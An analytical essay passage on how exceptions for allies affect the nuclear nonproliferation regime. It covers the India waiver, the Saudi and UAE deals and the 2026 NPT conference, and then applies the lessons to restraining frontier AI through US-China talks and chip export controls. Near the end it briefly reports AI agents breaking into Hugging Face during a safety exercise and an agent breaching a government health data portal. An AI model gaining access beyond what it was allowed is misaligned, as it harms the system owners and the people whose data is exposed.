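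A record of harmless exceptions may not be reassuring. Suppose that one of the next ten exceptions will make other states stop accepting the rule, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The first has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If five pass harmlessly, the sixth has a 20 per cent chance, and if eight do, the ninth has a 50 per cent chance. The risk from the next exception therefore grows with each harmless one. But other states may keep accepting the rule however many exceptions are made, and each harmless exception is also some evidence for that.

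In *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, Farrell (2013) introduces his article with Finnemore about Chelsea Manning's and Edward Snowden's leaks of American secrets. They thought the leaks did harm mainly by providing documented confirmation of what the United States was doing, more than by revealing anything new, because public proof makes it harder for Washington to act hypocritically without consequences.

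This fits Israel's bomb, which almost everyone believes exists but Israel has never acknowledged. It does not fit the exemption that the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India in 2008, because the suppliers announced that decision publicly and so were not hiding a gap between their stated rules and their conduct. Other governments could read the new terms and ask why they had not been given the same ones.

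*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American policy around the NPT's permanent extension in 1995, disputes the idea that legitimacy greatly limits a sole superpower. It argues that unmatched power let the United States entrench a regime that many states considered unjust, and that holdouts had found it easier to evade pressure when there were two superpowers. If so, exceptions may have been stable in the 1990s because discontented states had nowhere else to turn. That stability would be weaker than the kind Finnemore describes, since it could disappear as other great powers grew stronger.

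A great power also has options besides punishing a partner or openly abandoning the rule. The IAEA's Board found Libya non-compliant in 2004 without asking for any punishment. Washington could likewise acknowledge a partner's violation and explain why it was waiving the penalty, leaving the rule's meaning intact. Flexibility about penalties may well help a rule last, but that does not justify denying that a violation occurred.

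### Forecasts and new weapons programmes

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Chatham House calls the NPT's record of preventing proliferation impressive by historical standards, even after the treaty's third failed review conference in a row. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

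Later warnings of collapse have not come true either. Williams and Wolfsthal (2005), in *The NPT at 35*, declared the treaty in crisis. Since then, only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states, and it had already announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of what exceptions did, though. He was warning about what might happen if governments failed to act, but they negotiated a treaty, restricted exports and threatened their allies. The difference between his figures and the actual nine nuclear-armed states reflects these actions, along with any error in his judgement.

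The dates of new programmes are more useful. Kaplow's data run from 1968 to 2010 and show the following pattern.

| Period | Exceptions for friends | New weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–79 | Israel, tolerated from 1969 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea |
| 1980–89 | Pakistan, sanctions waived from 1981 | Iran (a second effort), North Korea, Romania, Yugoslavia |
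| 1990–99 | India and Pakistan, sanctions eased from 1998 | None |
| 2000–10 | Pakistan, later sanctions lifted from 2001; India, exempted by the suppliers in 2008 | Syria |

Efforts to get nuclear weapons were most common right after Washington's bargain with Israel, but most of the governments involved had other reasons to act. Pakistan was responding to India, and Argentina and Brazil to each other. South Korea feared that American troops would leave. Iraq and Libya are the most likely to have been responding to Israel's bomb, though both had ambitious rulers who might have wanted a bomb anyway.

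New programmes then became rarer while exceptions accumulated, the opposite of what we would expect if each exception quickly produced imitators. But the Cold War also ended in these years, and inspections improved after 1991. Kaplow partly attributes the small number of new programmes in the 1990s to good news about the regime itself, such as South Africa's disarmament and the end of the Argentine and Brazilian programmes. The data stop two years after India's exemption, so they are almost no help in judging its effects.

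### Measuring the treaty's effect

If the treaty did restrain its members during these decades, it did so while exceptions already existed. Researchers have found it hard to establish whether the treaty had this effect, because countries choose whether to join and membership alone does not show whether the treaty constrained them. Some governments join because they never wanted a bomb, and the treaty changes nothing for them. Others want one but join under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stand in their way. A later government may also regret a promise that an earlier one made.

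In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem by comparing similar countries. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, based on its other characteristics, then matched observations that were similar except that one country was a member and the other was not. In this matched sample, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

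The difference is large, and the result is clearer than earlier ones. Of 13 previous statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. But Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on what they could measure, and governments that want a bomb try to hide it. Their checks suggest that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS regards their study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

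The result is encouraging about the treaty but provides very little evidence about exceptions, because members and non-members alike lived in a world where Washington had excused Israel and Pakistan. Without those exceptions, the members' rate might have been 1.14 per cent or half that, and we cannot determine which by comparing members with non-members.

In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow tries to explain why the nonproliferation regime had succeeded despite repeated predictions of its collapse. In the chapter *Compliance*, he argues that each member will comply only as long as others do, and that members judge whether others will comply from the recent record. A long period with few violations therefore encourages compliance, while widespread cheating encourages more cheating.

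This effect might be strong. In most of the models in his earlier draft, the odds that a given member was seeking a bomb roughly doubled for each additional member seeking one compared with three years before.

Kaplow also checked whether governments were simply reacting to dangerous neighbours. If they were, countries outside the treaty should have reacted much as members did. Instead, members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek weapons when the record was improving, and more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. The second figure is hard to take literally, since it would mean that treaty membership predicts weapons-seeking when the record is worsening. It is probably due in part to the small number of programmes in the data. The direction of the results still supports his view that members care about the regime's reputation.

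His findings both help and hurt the case for stability. A regime with few known violations can build up confidence and survive occasional shocks. But if governments treat an exception as a sign that others will not keep the bargain, the same process could erode that confidence.

### No world without exceptions

The nonproliferation order survived its exceptions, but that does not show they were harmless. To judge their effect, we would have to compare the actual history with one in which the United States had cut off Pakistan throughout the 1980s, pressed Israel to disarm, and refused to help India in 2008. There might have been fewer nuclear programmes, but there might also have been more if Pakistan had tested earlier or the United States had lost interest in a treaty that kept hurting American partners.

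Other policies may also have offset the damage from exceptions. In an ISSF forum on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Fuhrmann observed that Miller's argument implies there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without Washington's nonproliferation policies. Sanctions, alliance guarantees and better inspections could have restrained countries that the exceptions had tempted to seek nuclear weapons. The governments that maintained the order would then have had to do extra work because of the exceptions.

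New programmes are so rare that even a substantial effect of exceptions would be hard to detect. Suppose an average of one new programme would start per decade without exceptions, and two with them. The expected total over the three decades after 1980 would then be three without exceptions and six with them. Kaplow's data show five, counting Iran's second effort. If programmes start independently of one another, the chance of exactly five is about 10 per cent at the lower rate and 16 per cent at the higher one, so the record is only weak evidence for either view.

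Waiting for more data may not solve this. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models on one period, tested how well they predicted others, and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over the nuclear age. So exceptions that did little harm when one superpower dominated might have different effects among three rival powers.

The record is evidence against the idea that a single exception soon leads many more states to acquire nuclear weapons. It cannot rule out slower damage, such as governments keeping open the option of building a bomb or becoming less willing to accept stricter inspections.

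## The argument that exceptions cause decay

New weapons programmes have become rare, so people who think exceptions are damaging the nonproliferation order look for slower changes. Members might want more in return for their cooperation, refuse stricter inspections, or stop helping to enforce the rules. An exception could lead to these changes by four routes:

- Precedent: a government sees another country get better terms and asks for the same.
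- Rival patrons: other great powers excuse friends of their own.
- Lost consent: members that accepted unequal rules in return for promises see the promises broken, and refuse new duties.
- Lost authority: the states that enforce the rules ignore them, and other governments stop trusting the system.

### Why decay can be hard to see

In the invented example, ten states want between 1 and 10 in return for giving up the bomb. The most the great powers could gain was 22, by attracting three states with a treaty and four more with side deals. Suppose they now publicly excuse a friendly state outside the ten, and each of the ten wants 1 more.

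State 7's abstention is worth 9 but would cost 10, including 2 for negotiating the deal, so the great powers leave it out. The treaty with states 1 to 3 costs 14 instead of 11, and the side deals with states 4 to 6 cost 24 instead of 21. The great powers pay 38 in total for six abstentions worth 54, so their net gain falls from 22 to 16.

The great powers' entire loss of 6 comes from paying each of the six remaining states 1 more. Losing state 7 doesn't change the total, because they had been paying exactly what its abstention was worth. A count of new nuclear states would therefore include state 7 but miss the higher payments to the other six.

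The loss depends on which states the exception affects, and is zero if it affects none. If it affects only states 4 to 10, which want the bomb most, the net gain falls to 19.

### Precedent: the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

A clause in a 2009 agreement shows that governments watch one another's terms. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and was the first country to accept this duty in an American nuclear cooperation agreement. It also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before receiving American nuclear exports. In return, according to the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), Washington confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. Egypt had won a similar assurance in 1981. If a neighbour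 gets a better deal, the UAE can ask to renegotiate its own, but it is not automatically released from its promises.

The UAE accepted these terms less than a year after the suppliers exempted India, so India's exception did not stop a new buyer from agreeing to the strictest conditions Washington had ever set. The UAE had no nuclear industry and little in common with India, and it reacted more to its neighbour Iran. When the 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran continue enriching uranium, the American congressman Ed Royce said the UAE's ambassador had told him the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich, but the country did not start doing so.

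A neighbour, Saudi Arabia, has now negotiated better terms from the United States in a nuclear agreement signed in July 2026. According to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026), the agreement provides for a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense. If the study finds that it would, the United States might build and run the plant itself to keep Saudi Arabia from acquiring the technology. If not, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years.

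The agreement would cap any enrichment at 5 per cent, or at 20 per cent if a second study supported it, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Saudi Arabia would not have to accept the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors would get extra access at 24 hours' notice, but only to sites involved in the cooperation with the United States. They would apparently have no new right to visit undeclared sites.

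Saudi Arabia has escaped conditions that Washington imposed on the UAE and urged other suppliers to adopt. This does not release it from any treaty duty, because the NPT allows members to enrich uranium under safeguards.

As of early December 2026, the agreement had not taken effect. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that it will do so after 14 December unless both houses of Congress vote to stop it, and that Donald Trump could veto their resolution. Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a resolution to block the deal expected the Senate to vote within days and called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". Trump has said that his approval depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the agreement's text does not include that condition. According to AGSI's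 *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement will probably enter into force, but the newly elected Democratic Congress could make it hard to carry out.

Supporters of the deal dispute that it weakens nonproliferation. Grossi, the IAEA's director, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, the energy specialist Jennifer Gordon argues that Saudi Arabia was going to buy nuclear technology from somebody, and that American involvement gives Washington continued influence over the programme. Kroenig, whose research on great powers' opposition to nuclear programmes supports Gavin, disagrees about enrichment, pointing out that Washington has restricted fuel-making technology even for friends such as South Korea.

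The Saudi agreement makes other states likely to demand similar concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the UAE will want the same relaxation, which the UAE has a written basis for requesting. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist the Additional Protocol, or a long pause in enrichment, if its rival Saudi Arabia can avoid both.

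The wording of an exception can also help later buyers. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but it accepted a suitable alternative arrangement with the IAEA until the buyer adopted the protocol. Members had in mind Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants. The Saudi inspection arrangement needs the IAEA Board's approval, so American officials could try to defend it under the same wording, although the Arms Control Association considers it a departure from the guidelines.

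Saudi Arabia's main concern in seeking enrichment was Iran's programme, not the precedent set by India. Its crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. We also cannot tell whether one concession led to another, because the White House announced its framework with Saudi Arabia in November 2025, the same month it dropped its opposition to South Korean enrichment. A single change of policy in Washington would explain both. The evidence for precedent is strongest where the second country resembles the first, can see what the first received, and has enough leverage to ask for the same. So far, that evidence concerns the terms of nuclear trade more than decisions to build weapons.

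### Rival patrons: India's exemption

Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, defended the Saudi terms by pointing to competition from China and Russia. "We're not the only show in town", he said, according to The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. The Arms Control Association doubts that either rival would have supplied enrichment technology. Both already cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy, but neither has supplied that technology, and Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime's fuel. But a great power may loosen its terms merely because it fears a rival will.

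The 2008 exemption for India is the most important case. George W. Bush had promised India civil nuclear trade in 2005. Because India would not join the NPT, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree by consensus to waive their requirement for full-scope safeguards. When they met in Vienna in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology.

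The United States revised its draft and lobbied the sceptics at the highest level. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly reaffirmed his country's moratorium on nuclear tests. The last holdouts dropped their objections the following day, and China, which had raised doubts late in the talks, did not block the decision. The final text provided for consultation if circumstances changed, but not for an automatic cut-off after a test. Any member could have vetoed the exemption, but a small country that did so would have defied both the United States and India.

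India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, place the civil plants under IAEA safeguards, and accept an additional protocol for them. It also promised to follow the suppliers' export guidelines, refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, support negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, and continue its moratorium on testing.

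These limits had some value, since they put 14 of India's 22 reactors under inspection. But India could keep making plutonium for weapons in the others, and the Arms Control Association notes that critics consider India's additional protocol weak. The commercial benefits also disappointed Washington, as no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s, and after India's exemption it agreed to build more. It claimed that a deal made before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004 covered them. The exemption gave China a better answer to American complaints, but China would probably have made the sales anyway. Russia shipped reactor fuel to India in 2001, before the exemption, over the objections of nearly every other supplier, including the United States.

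The ten-state example shows why competing patrons are hard to restrain. Suppose two great powers share the net gain equally, and each has a friend outside the ten whose goodwill is worth 4 to it. The first power to excuse its friend gains 4. The regime's net gain falls by 6, but that power bears only 3 of the loss, so it gains 1 overall. Its rival has the same incentive. A second exemption raises prices by another 1, pushes out state 6 and reduces the net gain to 11. Each power has now gained 4 and lost 5.5, so both are worse off than if neither had excused anyone.

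An exemption does not always produce a matching one, because a great power that has made an exception can still try to prevent the next. The United States refused Pakistan a deal like India's, and China has blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group since India applied in 2016.

Russia's protection of North Korea accompanied the decline of collusion, but it owes more to the war in Ukraine than to anything the United States did for India. According to OpenCanada, a paragraph on North Korea's weapons was dropped from the draft at the 2026 NPT conference, and Russia called the issue "closed". The evidence suggests that rivalry produces exceptions more often than the reverse. But once great powers are competing for friends, each exception makes the next one easier to defend.

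### Lost consent: the promise of 1995

The permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 came with a promise about Israel. Arab governments did not want to give up their leverage over the treaty while Israel stayed outside it. Fourteen of them proposed a resolution that named Israel, but the United States would not accept it. The United States, Russia and Britain then sponsored a milder version that named no country. It called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and urged states in the region outside the NPT to join. The conference adopted this version together with the decision to extend the treaty.

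Many Arab governments regard the resolution as part of what they received in exchange for permanent extension. But the extension took effect at once, while the zone depended on future negotiations with a country that had promised nothing. Fifteen years later, at the 2010 review conference, the parties agreed to hold a meeting on the zone in 2012. The United States announced shortly beforehand that the meeting would not take place. In 2013, Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory session for the next review conference.

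The draft final document of the 2015 NPT review conference would have required the UN Secretary-General to call a conference by March 2016 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, whether or not every country in the region agreed to the conference's terms. The United States, Britain and Canada objected in order to protect Israel, and their objection prevented the review conference from agreeing on a final document.

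Egypt and its allies stayed in the treaty and took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which has convened yearly meetings on the zone since 2019 without Israel or the United States. Egypt also refuses to accept the Additional Protocol while Israel stays outside the NPT. Since the treaty was made permanent, refusing such new duties has been one of the few forms of leverage dissatisfied members have left.

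Brazil also refuses the protocol, but for a different reason. Its defence strategy of December 2008 ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Although the strategy appeared three months after India's exemption, Brazil was objecting to the inequality written into the treaty. Both countries also have other motives. Brazil wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, and Egypt may not welcome more questions about the undeclared material that inspectors found there.

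Elsewhere, more states have accepted the protocol. Fewer than 100 had it in force when the suppliers exempted India, and the Arms Control Association now puts the number at 144. Overall, then, states have become more willing to accept new duties, although many of the newer adherents have little nuclear activity to inspect, and the refusals come from countries where the protocol would reveal more.

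Outright defiance is rarer still. *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* (Dalton, Kassenova and Williams, 2016) looks at Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Pakistan, which have advanced nuclear technology but did little to write the rules. These states criticise the order as unjust but mostly uphold it, because they prefer it to the insecurity that might follow its collapse. Regional concerns influence their nuclear policies more than any wish to change the global rules does. Dalton and colleagues suggest watching for deliberate breaches of established practice, since these would show that discontent had gone beyond speeches.

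### Measuring discontent in speeches

Pessimists often claim that nuclear and non-nuclear states want increasingly different things from the NPT. Barnum and Lo (2020) tested this claim in *Is the NPT unraveling?* using the statements governments make at review conferences, which they treat as comparable to party manifestos. They used Wordfish, a statistical method developed to place political parties on a scale based on their word choice.

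The method does not need anyone to decide in advance which words are hostile or friendly. It assumes that the expected number of times word *j* appears in speech *i* is

exp(α*ᵢ* + ψ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ*).

Here θ*ᵢ* is the speaker's position, α*ᵢ* allows for the length of the speech, ψ*ⱼ* allows for how common the word is, and β*ⱼ* measures how strongly the word separates speakers by position. If β is 0.7 for the word "discriminatory", a speaker one unit further along the scale should use it about twice as often. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the speeches. Researchers can then compare the average positions of nuclear and non-nuclear states from one conference to the next.

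Wordfish identifies the main difference in vocabulary between speeches, but the researcher has to interpret it. The difference could reflect disagreement about disarmament, or only that some speakers talk about reactors and others about war. Even a widening gap would not show that exceptions had caused it or that any government was complying less. A stable gap would be evidence against the claim that members are drifting apart, but a government can give the same speech every five years while becoming less willing to accept inspections.

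Attendance at meetings of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons illustrates the difficulty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reported that four NATO countries observed the first meeting in 2022 and three observed the second in 2023, but none attended in March 2025. America's allies were moving closer to nuclear deterrence while critics of the nuclear powers were as vocal as ever. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a likelier reason for the allies' shift than any exception Washington had made.

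### Lost authority: the attacks on Iran

The first three routes involve great powers excusing their friends. In 2025 and 2026, the United States and Israel instead used force against nuclear plants in Iran, a treaty member. On 22 June 2025, nine days after Israel's first strikes, the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Both have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had been inspecting the plants they bombed in 2025.

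Nothing in the NPT forbids an attack on an inspected plant, and the IAEA's Board had already found Iran non-compliant. The danger to the system is that other governments may conclude that declaring a plant to inspectors helps an enemy find it, which would give them a reason to hide material. They may also notice that North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack.

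The closest precedent for the 2025 attack on Iran is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing, so Washington at least defended the principle against its friend. In 2025 the United States was one of the attackers, and it could veto any similar resolution.

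Iran has cooperated much less since the attacks, but it had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, three years after Trump abandoned the 2015 agreement. Iran was complying with the agreement when Trump abandoned it, according to the Arms Control Association, and may have learned from his withdrawal that obeying the rules would not protect it from punishment.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. If the attacks had destroyed confidence in enforcement, we might expect fewer governments to support action against Iran. The Board's finding before the attacks passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Its referral to the Security Council, after both rounds of attacks, received 23 votes in favour, with 8 abstentions. The comparison is rough because the Board's membership changes each year and the two resolutions were different, but it gives no sign that governments had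 become less willing to hold Iran to its agreement.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The attacks had a clearer effect on diplomacy. When the parties met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, early drafts of the final document included findings about Iran's undeclared nuclear work and a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks. Negotiators removed both. According to the United Nations, the last draft kept only one paragraph on Iran, in brackets because the parties had not agreed to it, and general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities.

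That paragraph expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran already has this duty under the NPT, so singling the country out made the statement an accusation. According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected to the lack of any condemnation of the attacks.

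The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the draft to a decision. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), withholding the text spared everyone the blame, whereas tabling it would have forced an objector to block it in public. It was the third conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before.

The five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to delete disarmament commitments that had nothing to do with Iran, including a call to begin negotiations. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, accuses all five of failing to meet their Article VI duties. The five states could still collude to protect their own position, even though they could no longer agree on how to treat Iran or North Korea.

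Elbahtimy reports that by the end of the conference, even the treaty's usual supporters did not much care whether the draft final document passed. He rejects the common reassurance that inspections continue without one, because he thinks a treaty depends on its members' continued investment in it. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* notes that delegations were smaller than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement, which is some evidence that this investment is declining. But governments expected little from the conference, and they can send junior diplomats to a meeting that is likely to fail without doing any less to prevent proliferation. Non-nuclear states also overcame American opposition to keep support for the nuclear test ban in the draft.

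### Other explanations

Only four of the eleven review conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, agreed on a full final document. A simple theory of decay would not predict the last three agreements. The one in 2000 came after Washington eased sanctions on India and Pakistan, and the one in 2010 came less than two years after India's exemption.

Relations between the great powers explain this pattern better. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in 1985, and the United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, a month before the conference. The war in Ukraine explains the failure in 2022. Great-power conflict explains less of the 2015 failure, when the dispute was over Israel. The 2026 failure had several causes, and Chatham House thinks that North Korea or Ukraine might have prevented agreement if Iran had not. Wan (2026) likewise argues in *Looking Beyond the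 NPT Review Conference* that blaming the Iran dispute hides the weakness of the draft.

Stalled disarmament best explains Brazil's position and much of the anger at the five recognised powers. It would remain a grievance even if Washington treated every state outside the five alike. It explains Egypt's refusal much less well, because Egypt's demand concerns a single country.

Some governments also complain of double standards to excuse what they already want to do. After the Saudi agreement, an Iranian official said that "America has a history of discrimination" (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*). Iran began working on enrichment in the 1980s, so the Saudi agreement cannot have been its reason. One way to test such a complaint is to ask whether the government would behave differently if the exception ended. Egypt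 might accept the Additional Protocol if Israel joined the NPT, but Iran would probably still want to enrich even if Saudi Arabia did not.

A government that cites a real double standard as an excuse may still win sympathy from others, which makes it harder to assemble votes, sanctions or inspections against it. Finnemore's limit on hypocrisy depends on other governments reacting this way. The Board's votes on Iran suggest that, so far, disapproval of the attacks has not led other governments to tolerate Iran's breaches.

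The evidence for decay is therefore strongest when great powers need something new from other states, which is where Gibbons expected trouble. Egypt can refuse stricter inspections without breaking any promise, and the UAE can ask for looser terms without leaving the treaty. Both can tie their demands to a specific exception for a country in their own region. Rival patrons make the problem worse when they can supply what Washington withholds, as China did for Pakistan. The argument that the system has lost its authority because of the attacks on Iran is plausible, but it rests mainly on Iran's own behaviour. It would be much stronger if a state with no secret programme began to limit inspections for fear that they would help an attacker.

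## Lessons for a regime restraining frontier AI

No treaty limits frontier AI, so governments that wanted to restrain it would have to ask other states to accept new duties. In the nuclear field, resentment over exceptions has done the most damage when states were asked to take on new duties. The nuclear record is a good guide only where the conditions behind it also hold for AI. Two of those conditions were that the superpowers that negotiated the NPT already had the weapons they were denying to others, and that they had to coerce only a few determined states.

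### Would the United States and China police their own side?

Under collusion, each power restrains its own clients. For AI, these would be companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and partner countries that host large data centres.

Restraining frontier AI is easier because most development takes place in two countries, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Scher, Abecassis and their two coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all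 cognitive tasks.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then promised a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". At a summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The White House set no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that nobody had settled which incidents would justify using it or what each side would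 disclose.

In November Bessent announced that the two countries had launched the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. A government cannot police its own companies or reassure a rival if it does not know what those companies have done.

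Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists resembles the NPT bargain, because both powers would benefit and neither would give up anything of its own. Restraining their leading companies would be much harder. The 1968 treaty let the superpowers keep their arsenals, but an American limit on OpenAI would also limit American power, so it would be more like the later agreements that capped the superpowers' own missiles.

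In the game used earlier to illustrate collusion, a deal was worth making only if *b* + *c*, the benefit of letting a client arm plus the burden of stopping it, was less than *a* + *r*, the trouble the client causes plus the harm from the rival's client. With the invented values, the sums were 5 and 6, so a deal made sense. A leading AI company is probably worth more to its government than an ally's bomb was, so suppose *b* rises from 4 to 6. The sums are then 7 and 6, and both powers prefer to let their companies carry on. If serious accidents then raised *r* from 3 to 5, the sums would be 7 and 8, and a deal would make sense again.

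Accidents involving AI agents have begun to happen. VOA reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Despite these accidents, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that US-China relations will allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. So far, the talks support a prediction of cooperation against third parties much better than one of mutual restraint.

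### Chips and the suppliers' advantage

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The nuclear suppliers never controlled their market so tightly, although China is developing its own chip supply chain.

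In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy American AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, faced a basic cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, which companies could exceed if they met security conditions. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class.

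The rule would have created something like a club with written terms. Washington has since negotiated country by country, and the Gulf states have done well. Before 2025, Washington had blocked large chip sales to them, fearing that the chips would reach China, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

| Country | Chips | Terms or status |
|---|---|---|
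| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000, approved in 2025 | A further deal with Nvidia covers about 27,000, most of them subject to final agreements |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000, approved in 2025 | Two local companies have needed no licence since July 2026 |
| Qatar | 300,000, approved in November 2026 | Up to 200,000 for American-owned data centres, the rest for a state company |
| Israel | More than 200,000 by 2030 | Planned by Nvidia's partners |

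The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports the further Saudi deal, and the other figures in the table come from WSJ.

The UAE received the most generous treatment. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved it into the export-control group for America's closest partners and allowed the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 to buy advanced chips without a licence. The department cited the UAE's help against Iran, including in the war that began in February, and its role as a major trading partner and investor (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Neither reason bears on whether the chips could be diverted or what anyone might train on them. Ronald Reagan similarly waived sanctions on Pakistan because it was helping in the war in neighbouring Afghanistan.

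These deals suggest how Washington would treat its friends if it controlled access to AI under a treaty. They are not exemptions in the full nuclear sense, because no agreed limit on AI applies to the Gulf states, and the Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the 2025 approvals. Competition cannot fully explain the generous terms, since no rival chip yet matches Nvidia's for training (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026). Unlike the nuclear exporters of the 1970s, the United States has loosened its terms while it still dominates the market.

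Qatar's approval is more than eight times the size of those granted to its neighbours a year earlier. This does not prove that each Gulf state is using earlier approvals as precedents to demand more, because Nvidia's output has also grown and a single change of policy in Washington could explain all the approvals.

### A threat, a treaty and a club

Proposals for restraining AI differ over how much to rely on agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can restrain one another without a treaty. In their view, any state close to dominating the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also propose that the great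 powers keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and "small pariah states".

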